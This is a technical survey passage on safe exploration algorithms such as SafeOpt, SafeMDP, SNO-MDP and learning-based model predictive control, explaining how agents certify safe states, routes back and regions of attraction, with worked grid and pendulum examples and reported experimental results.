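Suppose the agent can learn g only to within an error of ε. Sui and colleagues describe what it could certify in one step from a set S as

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {s : g(s′) − ε − L · dist(s′, s) ≥ h for some s′ in S}.

Applying this step repeatedly from the seed until it adds no new states gives the limit set R̄_ε(S₀). In the row of cells, R̄₀(S₀) contains cells 0 to 3. The set is the same with ε = 0.2, but with ε = 0.5 the expansion is guaranteed to reach cell 2 but not cell 3, because 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 is negative.

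If the intervals hold, then after enough measurements

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ S_t ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The right side follows from the same inequalities as the safety proof, because any state that can be certified from a lower bound could also be certified from the true value. Proving the left side requires an argument about progress.

While S_t stays the same, SafeOpt keeps measuring the widest remaining interval, and the greatest width after n such rounds is at most √(C β² γ / n). Here C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ), with λ again the variance of the noise. After about C β² γ / ε² rounds, every expander's interval is therefore narrower than ε. If any state in R̄_ε(S₀) is still missing, that accuracy is enough to certify a new one. If none is missing, this part of the work is done. The set can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times, because each growth adds at least one state. Putting this together, Sui and colleagues proved that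 SafeOpt finds a state whose value is within ε of the best in R̄_ε(S₀) after at most t* rounds, where t* is the smallest number with

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

For a finite set of states such a t* always exists, because γ grows only logarithmically.

The bound is far too high to predict how long the expansion will take. For the five cells with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and ε = 0.2, t* is about 160,000 if β is 5 and γ is 30. Yet the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.02, so 25 readings in each of the four reachable cells would give intervals of width 0.2 at the same β. The theorem guarantees that the expansion finishes, but estimating the time it will take requires simulations.

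#### Separated safe regions

If the row continued beyond cell 4 with a cell where g is −0.2, followed by a long stretch of safe cells, the agent would never certify any cell in that stretch, even if all of them were excellent. A lower bound at s′ certifies every state within some radius, and if the intervals hold, all of those states are safe. The radius therefore can't extend past the unsafe cell, because it would then include that cell. The same is true in two dimensions if a closed ring of unsafe states surrounds the certified set, because any straight line from s′ to a state outside the ring passes through an unsafe state that is closer to s′.

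A designer who suspects that there is a better region elsewhere needs a second seed there, or some other source of knowledge about it.

#### Certifying a state by its own interval

Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm that learns g only to within ε can certify a state outside R̄_ε(S₀). This is true of algorithms that rely on L alone. But the Gaussian process also gives an interval for each unvisited state, and in a variant of SafeOpt the agent certifies s if

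max{ℓ(s′) − L · dist(s′, s), ℓ(s)} ≥ h.

The variant is just as safe, since g(s) ≥ ℓ(s) whenever the interval at s contains g(s). If readings at cells 2 and 3 narrowed the interval at cell 4 to between 0.05 and 0.6, the agent could certify cell 4 after all. But the variant's bound on the number of rounds is weaker, because it uses the size of the whole set D in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1.

In practice, many users drop the Lipschitz rule and rely on the intervals alone, so they don't have to choose L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for requiring an extra critical setting like L and for dividing the domain into a finite number of points. Its method uses the Gaussian process directly to find the most informative safe measurement. But without L, safety depends entirely on the kernel and β.

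### SafeOpt in use

The original experiments, from 2015, compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB always measures the state with the highest upper bound and ignores safety. Safe-UCB does the same but only among certified states. Sui and colleagues first ran all three on 100 random functions, each on a 50-by-50 grid and with 100 different seeds. They drew the functions from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms used, so the model was guaranteed to be correct. GP-UCB took a number of unsafe measurements, while the other two very rarely did. SafeOpt found better values on average than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because it didn't measure unpromising states at the edge of its certified set, even when better states lay beyond them.

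Two tests used real data. In one, the algorithms recommended films from a database of 943 users' ratings, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, but GP-UCB's fourth was unsafe. The other test used recordings of 351 spinal stimulations in rats. In both tests, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set but on rare occasions made an unsafe choice. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) then applied the algorithm to flying robots. In this setting, a "state" is a choice of controller settings, the seed is a controller already known to work, and each new controller's performance must stay above a minimum.

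SafeOpt decides where to measure next by comparing the widths of intervals. This works when safety and reward are the same function, but often they are not. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues give the example of temperature and gripping force, whose uncertainties have different units. Their algorithm, StageOpt, avoids the comparison by first measuring only expanders until the safe set stops growing, and then looking for the highest reward inside that set. It also allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold and Lipschitz constant, and certifies a state only if it passes for all of them. A hospital could ask a patient only about comfort in the first stage and measure effectiveness later.

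In 2018 simulations with 100 measurements per run, StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good rewards sooner. A third method, constrained expected improvement, limits the chance of a violation only at each step, so Sui, Zhuang and colleagues divided the overall limit of 0.1 by the number of steps to make the comparison fair. Under this strict limit, the method failed to find the best point.

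They also tested StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia, who went through 564 trials of spinal stimulation over ten weeks to improve grip. None of the patterns that StageOpt chose was unsafe. The doctors were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the doctors' own best choice. This is encouraging, but there was only one patient. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, and some of the improvement over ten weeks of rehabilitation may have come from the patient's recovery.

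Trying a new antenna setting in a mobile phone network can take a day. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted the tilt and beam width of simulated antennas while keeping enough users connected. Their method, CoSBO, starts from a version of SafeOpt for several constraints and adds data from another antenna. It compares how the antennas respond to a different setting, copies ten data points from the best match, and treats them as less certain than the new antenna's own measurements. In one run, the copied data gave CoSBO three separate safe regions at the start. An agent with a single seed and the Lipschitz rule could not have moved between them.

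CoSBO was tested on 15 simulated networks with ten starting points each. It found the best tilt about seven measurements earlier than the version without shared data, which could save a week on a real network. The difference was small for beam width, and the two methods performed about equally with poorly matched antennas.

CoSBO certifies each setting by its own interval, without a Lipschitz constant. Castell Blasco and Bouton set the squared multiplier to 2, far below the values in the theorems, as Turchetta and colleagues did for the rover. They also scaled each function by its true minimum and maximum, which they knew only because the networks were simulated. When they repeated the test with a kernel for smoother functions, CoSBO explored more widely, but they warn that the larger certified set also raises the risk of choosing an unsafe setting.

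## Certifying the way there and the way back

Unlike a doctor choosing a stimulation setting, a rover has to pass through other states to reach the one it will measure. A safe square is useless if every route to it crosses an unsafe one, and a square the rover cannot leave, like the crater floor, ends its exploration.

### A recall at a random time

Moldovan and Abbeel built the way back into their definition of safety. The agent leaves a home state and follows an exploration policy π_o until a random time T, when its operators recall it. From then on it follows a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

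P(the agent reaches home | π_o until T, then π_r) ≥ p.

The user chooses p. The probability covers both chance in the agent's motion and its ignorance of the terrain, which Moldovan and Abbeel represent with a probability for every possible map. The recall is equally likely at every step. In their Mars simulation, the chance of recall was 1 in 1,000 per step, so the rover had about 1,000 steps on average before it had to turn back.

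This condition applies to policies, and a list of safe states cannot replace it. Suppose a loose slope ends the mission in 10% of crossings. One trip out and back crosses it twice and succeeds with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which meets a required probability of 0.8. Two trips succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the slope is acceptable for one trip but not for two.

The definition also requires one return policy for all the maps that the agent considers possible. If the way home is on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest, and a wrong turn is final, a way home certainly exists but the agent doesn't know which way to turn.

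Planning with the average of all the maps is easier but can badly overstate safety. Suppose the rover can climb the slope out of a valley in half of the possible maps but not in the other half. In the average map, every attempt has a 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying will almost surely get out. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good. When Moldovan and Abbeel used the average map on the Martian terrain with p = 0.98, the rover did as poorly as one with no safety constraint.

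Deciding whether any policy meets the true condition is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They use the average map but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. If the agent believes a move works with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is zero for a move the agent is sure about and largest when q is 0.5. The planner first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps this bound at or above p. The agent repeats the whole calculation after every step.

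In the 2012 simulation, the rover explored a 2 by 1 kilometre area for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it learned by the fall in the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of its height map. Entropy fell by 7,680 with p = 0.98, 12,660 with p = 0.90 and 35,975 with p = 0.70, but by only 3,214 for the unconstrained rover, which got stuck in the crater. The gain at p = 0.70 required accepting a 30% chance of not getting home. With p = 1, the rover could not explore at all.

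### Reach, return and repeat

SafeMDP replaces this calculation with operations on sets. Turchetta and colleagues assume that action a in state s always leads to the same next state f(s, a), and that the agent knows f, so only g is uncertain. The agent can therefore check whether a path back through certified states exists, instead of computing a probability of return.

Let X be the set of states that the agent has certified so far, and let S be the states that now pass the safety test. Two operators describe the moves between them:

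R_reach(X) = X ∪ {s : f(s′, a) = s for some s′ in X and some action a}

R_ret(S, X) = X ∪ {s in S : f(s, a) is in X for some action a}

The first adds every state the agent can reach from X in one move. The second, R_ret, adds the states in S from which the agent can reach X in one move. Some ways back take several moves, so the agent applies R_ret again with the enlarged set in place of X, repeating this until the set stops growing. The result, R̄_ret(S, X), contains all the *returnable states*, from which the agent can get back to X without leaving S.

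In round t, the agent computes the set S_t of states that pass the Lipschitz rule, starting from its previous certified set Ŝ_{t−1}. The new certified set is

Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R_reach(Ŝ_{t−1}) ∩ R̄_ret(S_t, Ŝ_{t−1}).

#### A grid with a safe dead end

Take a grid of eight squares, with square 1 as the seed.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The rover can drive between neighbouring squares in both directions, with a few exceptions. It can drop from 1 to 5 and from 2 to 3, but cannot climb back. A cliff also prevents any move between 3 and 7 or between 4 and 8. Square 7 is unsafe. To keep the example short, suppose the readings have already shown all the other squares to be safe, so S is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8} in every round.

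The return operator starts with {1}. Its first pass adds square 2, which has a move to 1. The second adds 6, which has a move to 2, and the third adds 5, which has a move to 6. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the returnable states are 1, 2, 5 and 6. From 3 and 4 the rover can only drive back and forth between those two squares, and from 8 it can only drive to 7.

The reach operator gives {1, 2, 5}. All three squares are safe and returnable, so they form the certified set after the first round. Square 5 qualifies even though its way back runs through 6, which the rover has not certified yet, because 6 only needs to have passed the safety test. In the second round, 6 is one move from the certified set and joins it. The third round adds no squares.

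Squares 3 and 4 are safe. The rover could drive between them forever without a violation, so a rule that required only a safe next action would allow it to enter them. Square 8 is also safe, but the rover could reach it only through square 7.

Dead ends like this one occur only where the rover can make a move it cannot reverse. On an open grid where every move can be reversed, the Lipschitz rule also certifies the routes, because a lower bound at s′ that certifies a square three moves away also certifies the closer squares on a direct route there. The return check matters when the terrain has ledges, when a vehicle has momentum, or when the agent certifies each state by its own interval and may find a safe patch beyond an unsafe one.

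In the Mars simulation, the rover does not know about the ledges in advance, and f models the terrain as flat. Each move has its own state in the model, and a steep climb appears only as an unsafe value of g at that state. Driving into a crater therefore passes the safety test but driving out does not, so the return operator excludes the crater floor.

#### What the checks guarantee

The agent can travel between any two certified states through states that have passed the safety test. This is true of the seed by assumption. Suppose it is also true of Ŝ_{t−1}. The agent has a route back to Ŝ_{t−1} from any state in Ŝ_t, and every new state is one move from some state in Ŝ_{t−1}. The agent can therefore get from one new state to another by returning to the old set, crossing it and making one more move.

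Because these checks use only the known function f and the set S_t, they add no chance of error. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path is safe, as in SafeOpt. SafeOpt's result on how far the safe set expands also holds, except that R̄_ε(S₀) now contains only the states that an agent with accuracy ε can certify, reach and return from.

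The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's. It does not count the driving between measurements, which can be long because the next expander to measure may be at the other end of the certified set.

The 2016 test compared SafeMDP with four alternatives on a single Martian map to show what happens without each part of the method. One corner has a hill that the rover cannot climb, and another has a crater that it cannot leave. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but not for safety crossed the edge of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move, because every square has a way back if slopes are ignored. A rover that moved at random also eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version that kept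 both checks but measured the most uncertain certified state, whether or not it was an expander, stayed safe but covered little ground. SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the area that it could safely reach.

### Exploring only what a task needs

SafeMDP maps everything it can reach. If a rock worth sampling is to the north, the rover wastes much of its time mapping the south.

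Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced GoOSE in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) to avoid this. GoOSE works with an ordinary exploration algorithm that does not account for safety and selects the next state to visit. If that state is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent takes only measurements that could help certify that state.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds on GoOSE and describes how an agent chooses where to take a reading. The agent lists the states that are in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one, and ranks them by a rough measure of how close they are to the target. For the highest-ranked states, it looks for nearby certified states that are still uncertain and where a favourable reading could certify the ranked states. If it finds one, it drives there and takes a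 reading; otherwise, it moves down the ranking.

GoOSE needs another algorithm to choose its targets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, which learns an unknown reward as well as an unknown g. In the first stage, the rover expands the certified set much as SafeMDP does and records rewards along the way. In the second, it stays inside that set and looks for the policy with the highest reward, assuming that each state's reward is as high as the data allow. As long as the certificates are right, the second stage adds no risk.

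The first stage can take up most of a mission, so Wachi and Sui added a rule for stopping it early. The rover plans as if it could enter any state in the optimistic set, using the highest plausible reward for each uncertified state and the lowest plausible reward for each certified one. If the best plan still never leaves the certified set, a larger set would not help, and the rover moves on to the second stage.

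Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, SNO-MDP comes close to the best certifiable policy in all but a limited number of steps. They bound the length of the first stage in steps, whereas SafeMDP's bound is on the number of measurements. Their bound is larger by a factor equal to the travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. The proof also covers the stopping rule, but the rule treats every state in the optimistic set as safe, so an area with high reward but uncertain safety can keep the rover exploring for a long time. A practical version weights each uncertified state by the probability that it is safe, which gives up the guarantee on reward but does not affect safety.

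One experiment compared the methods on another piece of Martian terrain, a grid of 40 by 30 squares with a randomly generated reward. Scores were scaled so that an agent that knew g and the reward from the start earned 1.00. SNO-MDP earned 0.81 with the practical stopping rule, 0.78 with the exact one and 0.49 with neither. SafeMDP, which ignores reward, earned 0.34. An earlier method that pursued reward and safety together earned 0.59, more than SNO-MDP without early stopping. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from stopping early. No method took an unsafe action, but all of them used a fixed multiplier for their intervals, which the theorem does not cover.

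### An average in place of the Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has to invert a matrix that gains a row and a column with every reading. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the readings makes it eight times as long, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer.

In September 2026, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, presented CoLSafe-MDP. It keeps SNO-MDP's two stages and the reach and return operators, but estimates g by a weighted average of nearby readings:

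ĝ(s) = [K(s, s₁) y₁ + … + K(s, s_t) y_t] / κ(s).

Here y_i is the reading at state s_i, and κ(s) is the sum of the weights K(s, s_i). A weight is positive and at most 1 if s_i lies within a distance b of s, and zero otherwise. This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, introduced in two papers from 1964.

For each state, the agent keeps running sums of the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights. A new reading changes these sums only for states within distance b, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings. This works because the set of states is finite and the agent knows in advance every state where it will need an estimate.

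If ν(s) is the sum of the squared weights, R the size of the noise and |D| the number of states, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|ĝ(s) − g(s)| ≤ L b + (R/κ(s)) √(2(1 + ν(s)) ln(2|D| √(1 + ν(s)) / δ))

for all states and all times at once. The same statement covers the estimate of the reward, which is why |D| has a factor of 2 in front of it. If there are no readings within distance b, the interval is infinite.

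The first term, L b, accounts for averaging readings from places where g may differ from g(s) by as much as L b. The second term comes from the noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. In the synthetic tests, Murali and colleagues used a grid of 400 squares with L = 0.08, b = 1, R = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, and gave all readings within distance b the same weight. The bound is then about 0.33 after one nearby reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below L b = 0.08.

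This floor makes the expansion more cautious. An agent that knew g exactly at s′ could certify a state one unit away if g(s′) were at least h + 0.08. When the agent uses the average instead, the lower bound at s′ can be as much as 0.16 below the true value even after unlimited readings, so the agent may need g(s′) to be as high as h + 0.24. A smaller b lowers the floor but leaves fewer readings in each average.

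By the safety theorem, g(s_t) ≥ h at all times t with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is the same induction as for SafeOpt, with the new intervals in place of the old ones. It needs only a known L and a limit on how often the readings have large errors, not a bound B on the norm of g. But L now appears both in the intervals and in the step from one state to the next, so too low a value would undermine both.

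Murali and colleagues ran the Mars test on a 40-by-40 grid in which about a sixth of the squares were too steep. They compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP using the exact stopping rule.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations in the first stage | 0 | 1 |
| Violations in the second stage | 0 | 0 |
| Computing time, first stage | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
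| Computing time, second stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The reported count of 1,979 certified states cannot be right as it stands, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, of which about 1,330 are safe. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the claim that the method found nearly three times as many safe states needs confirmation. SNO-MDP is also designed to stop expanding its set once a larger one is not expected to bring more reward, so its smaller set is partly intended. SNO-MDP's one violation does not contradict its theorem, because Murali and colleagues ran it with a fixed multiplier.

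The saving in computing time is more convincing, because it follows from the way the two estimates work. In the synthetic tests, CoLSafe-MDP's time hardly changed between 50 and 300 rounds, while the Gaussian process became steadily slower. But CoLSafe-MDP needs more rounds, as its designers acknowledge, and a real rover has to drive somewhere and take a reading in each one. Ten seconds of computing may well be preferable to the extra driving, unless the rover has to decide within a fraction of a second.

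### When a move can end in more than one place

All of these set-based methods assume that a move ends where the agent intended. In the grid of eight squares, suppose that a rover driving up from 6 to 2 slips sideways into 3 one time in ten. SafeMDP would still send it down to 5, because it can return through 6 and 2 if every move goes as intended, but one trip in ten would end in the dead end.

Shinde and colleagues redefine the operators for such cases. A state s in S now counts as having a way back to X if some action there meets two conditions:

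P(next state is in X) > 0 and P(next state is in S) = 1.

The action must have some chance of leading back, and all of its possible outcomes must lie in S. As before, the agent applies the operator repeatedly until the set stops growing.

With a 10% slip, square 6 still passes this first calculation, because driving up from it may lead to 2, and the other outcome, 3, is a safe square. But the rover has no way back from 3. The agent therefore repeats the entire calculation with S replaced by the set it has just found, {1, 2, 5, 6}. Square 6 now fails because 3 is outside the set, and 5 fails because its only way back was through 6. Another repetition changes nothing, so the rover is left with squares 1 and 2.

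In the final set, the agent returns with probability one even though no single attempt is certain to work. From every state, some sequence of outcomes leads back within n moves, where n is the number of states. Let q be the smallest probability of such a sequence over all states. A failed attempt leaves the agent inside the set, where it can try again, so the chance that it has not returned after k blocks of n moves is at most (1 − q)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. The return may take a long time if q is small.

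The way to a new state must also be certified, because an agent that aims for one new state may land in another. The arrival operator adds a new state to the certified set only if the agent can reach it by an action whose possible outcomes are all safe states from which the agent can return.

These conditions allow no risk from the motion. A slip with a probability of one in a million would remove squares 5 and 6, just as one with a probability of one in ten does. Moldovan and Abbeel's level p can allow a small risk, but the calculation is much harder.

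Shinde and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, but the two operators depend only on which outcomes are possible. A model that puts the chance of a slip at 5% when it is really 20% gives the same certified set, but a model that leaves out the slip can send the robot into a dead end.

#### Continuous positions

The discrete method does not carry over to a robot that can be anywhere on a table and whose motion has normally distributed errors. Such errors have no upper limit, so no bounded set contains every possible outcome. Tracking the exact shape of a set in a continuous space also takes a lot of computation.

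In the continuous version, the agent instead estimates the average and spread of g over everywhere a move might end. It permits the move if the average minus β times the spread is at least h. This calculation approximates the values of g as normally distributed. To cover the path between two states, Shinde and colleagues also raise the threshold by L/2 times the longest possible step, since g could dip by that much halfway.

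The continuous version doesn't check that the robot can return, so the robot can get stuck, and there is no longer a proof that it can always continue.

Another version is for a robot arm that has to push past bottles of unknown weight. The state is the position of the gripper relative to each object, and a violation means tipping any object too far. Because the objects move, the certified set can shrink, which never happens in SafeMDP.

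#### Simulations and hardware

Shinde and colleagues compared each version with a GoOSE-based method that ignores randomness in the motion. For a fair comparison, they let this baseline replan whenever it detected that its next planned state was unsafe.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Committed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
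| | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| Ground robot, continuous positions, 425 runs per method | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with β lowered when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | The same, with β lowered when stuck | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Arm among objects, 55 trials, β lowered when stuck | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less noise assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more noise assumed | 76.4% | 0% |
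| | Baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |

The grid test was hard because a move had only a 35% probability of ending in the intended square, and otherwise ended in one of the two squares diagonally next to it. The 80 trials produced no violations, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out a true violation rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence.

With continuous positions, the standard method neither reached the goal nor committed a violation in about 23% of runs. This share fell to less than 2% when the robot could lower β step by step each time it found nothing new to explore. Excessive caution therefore probably caused most of the unfinished runs, since a lower β would not have freed a robot from a physical trap. However, violations also rose from 6.8% to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

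Shinde and colleagues tested their method on a real arm with a spatula and Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. In both an easy and a hard arrangement of the cans, the arm reached the other side of the table without tipping a can too far. They do not report how many times they ran the test. The only other controller they tested on the arm headed straight for the goal and knocked the cans over, so the evidence for an advantage over GoOSE comes only from the simulations.

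## Growing the safe region when the dynamics are unknown

The rover knew where each move would take it and had to learn which squares were safe. With many machines it is the other way round. Engineers know that a walking robot must not fall over, but they may have its mass or friction slightly wrong, so they cannot predict exactly how it will respond to a motor command. The agent then has to learn the function f in

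s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state and a_t the action at step t. The less the agent knows about f, the more outcomes it has to allow for, and the further it must stay from danger. Data narrow the range of outcomes and let it go further, but it can collect data only inside the region it has already certified.

### States from which a pendulum recovers

Suppose a motor balances a rod upright. The rod's state is its angle from the vertical and its speed of rotation. The motor's greatest torque is half the torque that gravity exerts on the rod when it is horizontal. Gravity's torque is proportional to the sine of the angle, so the motor cannot lift the rod back up from rest at more than 30° from the vertical. If the rod is already swinging outwards, this limit is smaller.

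The *region of attraction* of a policy is the set of starting states from which the policy brings the system to its goal, here the upright position, without ever leaving the set. Checking a state directly would mean following its path forever. A *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, makes this unnecessary. Let V(c) be the *level set* of all states with v(s) ≤ c. If v falls at every step from every state in V(c) except the goal, then V(c) lies in the region of attraction. Each step lowers v, so the system stays in V(c). Because v and the dynamics are continuous, v cannot level off above zero, so the system approaches the goal.

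The usual picture is a ball rolling down into a bowl, with v as its height. For many mechanical systems, energy is a good candidate for v. Another is the total future penalty under a policy that receives a positive penalty at every step until it reaches the goal, since the remaining total shrinks with each step.

All this requires knowing f. In simulations of a 150-gram pendulum half a metre long, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) computed a region from a model with the wrong mass and friction. This region was larger than the true one, so it included states from which the pendulum falls. The paper's learning algorithm instead began with angles up to 5° and speeds up to 10° per second, and used data to enlarge this region for one fixed policy.

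### A level set that grows

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) also lets the policy improve. A Gaussian process predicts the next state, with mean μ(s, a) and spread σ(s, a). Each round has five steps.

1. Bound the value of v after a move. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, this value is at most u(s, a) = v(μ(s, a)) + L_v β σ(s, a).
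2. Check on a grid of states whether v must fall. A grid state s passes under the policy π if u(s, π(s)) < v(s) − L_Δ τ.
3. Choose the policy and the level c that give the largest V(c) in which every grid state passes.
4. Among the pairs of a state in V(c) and an action with u(s, a) ≤ c, try the one for which the next value of v is most uncertain.
5. Update the Gaussian process and repeat.

The margin L_Δ τ in step 2 covers the states between grid points. No state is further than τ from the grid, and the change in v over one step varies by at most L_Δ per unit of distance. Here L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

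Suppose the margin is 0.03. At a grid state with v = 0.50, the model predicts that v will fall to 0.40, and the uncertainty could add 0.05. The upper bound is 0.45, which is below 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47, so the state passes. At another state, v is 0.80 and the prediction is 0.70, but the uncertainty could add 0.15, so v might rise to 0.85 and the state fails. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.05, the bound becomes 0.75, which is below 0.77, and the state passes.

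Until then, a state with v = 0.90 stays outside the certified region even if it passes the check itself, because the system could move from it to the failing state, and from there v might rise again.

The action in step 4 can push the pendulum outwards instead of lowering v, as long as the next state is certain to be in V(c), because the current policy can bring the pendulum back from there. The agent can therefore learn about actions that its own policy would never choose.

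With probability at least 1 − δ, V(c) lies inside the true region of attraction in every round, and none of the actions the agent tries takes the system out of that region. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that, after enough measurements, the agent can safely try every pair that an agent knowing the next value of v to within ε could certify from the same seed. The required number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's bound. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the theorem limits the certificate error δ and doesn't use the budgets α and d. A violation here means leaving the region of attraction. A designer who also requires g(s) ≥ h can stop at the largest level set on which that holds.

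The theorem assumes that the designers know the Lipschitz constants and a bound B on the norm of the model's error, and that they can supply a Lyapunov function and a policy that works close to the goal. The agent must also be able to measure any pair it selects in step 4, although nobody can simply place a real pendulum at a chosen angle and speed. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this requirement amounts to having a simulator that can start anywhere, which rules out ordinary online learning.

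In the 2017 test, a small neural network controlled a simulated pendulum. The pendulum in the prior model had too little mass and no friction, so the initial policy worked only in a small area. After 50 data points the certified region was much larger but still inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, as in the rover simulations, so the theorem does not apply to this result. They also replaced the joint optimisation in step 3, which is intractable, with ordinary training of the policy followed by a search for the largest c. That change does not affect safety but removes the guarantee on how far the region grows.

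The grid is a more serious obstacle for machines with more joints. With 100 values per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid states. A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions (six angles and six speeds) and would need 10²⁴ states.

### A plan that always ends in safety

An agent can avoid the grid by checking only the path it is about to take. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the designers know a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the agent inside it. For a car, the safe region might be driving slowly in the middle of the lane. Outside the region, the agent must always have a plan for getting back.

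The agent knows its present state exactly but can only enclose the next one in a set. For the step after that, it has to consider every state in the set as well as the model's error at that point, so the next set is usually larger. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids, because a computer can describe them compactly and check quickly whether they lie within the constraints. In one dimension, if the current set extends a distance r to each side of its centre, the next one extends

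r′ = |A| r + βσ + L_∇ r²/2 + L_e r.

A is the slope of the prior model with respect to the state, L_∇ bounds how fast the model's slopes change, and L_e is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error. The first term carries the old uncertainty forward, the second adds the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre, and the other two account for the error from replacing curved functions with simpler ones.

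Suppose r′ = 1.2r + 0.05. Starting from zero, r is 0.05 after one step, 0.27 after four and 0.37 after five. A plan of fixed actions soon becomes useless at this rate, so the plans include small corrections that push the system back towards the centre of each set. If these corrections reduce the factor from 1.2 to 0.6, r never exceeds 0.125.

At every step, the agent looks for a plan of T actions for which every set satisfies the constraints and the last set lies entirely in the safe region. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and plans again. If it finds none, it carries out the next action of its previous plan. When that plan runs out, the system is back in the safe region and the backup controller takes over.

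Koller and colleagues prove that an agent starting in the safe region meets all constraints forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee does not weaken with the number of steps because, with that probability, the intervals for f hold for all states, actions and rounds at once, and every ellipsoid the agent computes then contains the true state. As before, δ limits the probability of ever violating a constraint when the motion is deterministic. The guarantee requires a bound on the norm of the model's error, a smooth prior model and a backup controller that works despite that error. The designers' safe region never grows, but as the agent learns more about f, the ellipsoids shrink, and it can travel further out and still have a certified way back.

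In the pendulum simulations, the agent started with 25 measurements from the safe region. Koller and colleagues compared plans of one to five steps by how much information the agent gathered. One-step plans kept it too close to the safe region. Four-step plans worked best, and with five steps the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region. In a run of 200 steps without resets, the agent learned more if it also made a second plan purely for exploration, with the same first action as the safe plan. This helped at every plan length except one step. β was fixed at 2 here too.

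*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) added a second way of computing the sets and a test on a cart that balances a pole. As and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need a lot of computation at every step and aren't guaranteed to find a good policy.

### From sets of states to sets of policies

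Both methods assume that no random disturbances affect the motion. As and colleagues allow normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, but their safe set contains policies rather than states. A policy π is safe if its expected cost J(π) is at most d.

J depends on the unknown dynamics. The agent therefore keeps the set of all models that fit its intervals so far and computes P(π), the highest expected cost of π under any of them. It certifies a new policy π if there is a certified policy π′ with

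P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This is the Lipschitz rule from SafeOpt with policies in place of states. D limits how much more π can cost than π′:

D(π, π′) = E[Σ_t min(L_c Δ_t, 2C) + T C min(L_f Δ_t/ω, 1)].

Δ_t is the distance between the actions that the two policies choose at step t, and the average is over episodes of π′. C is the highest possible cost of one step, T is the number of steps, L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, and ω is the standard deviation of the noise in the motion. The first term accounts for the direct effect of a different action on the cost, and the second for its effect on the next state.

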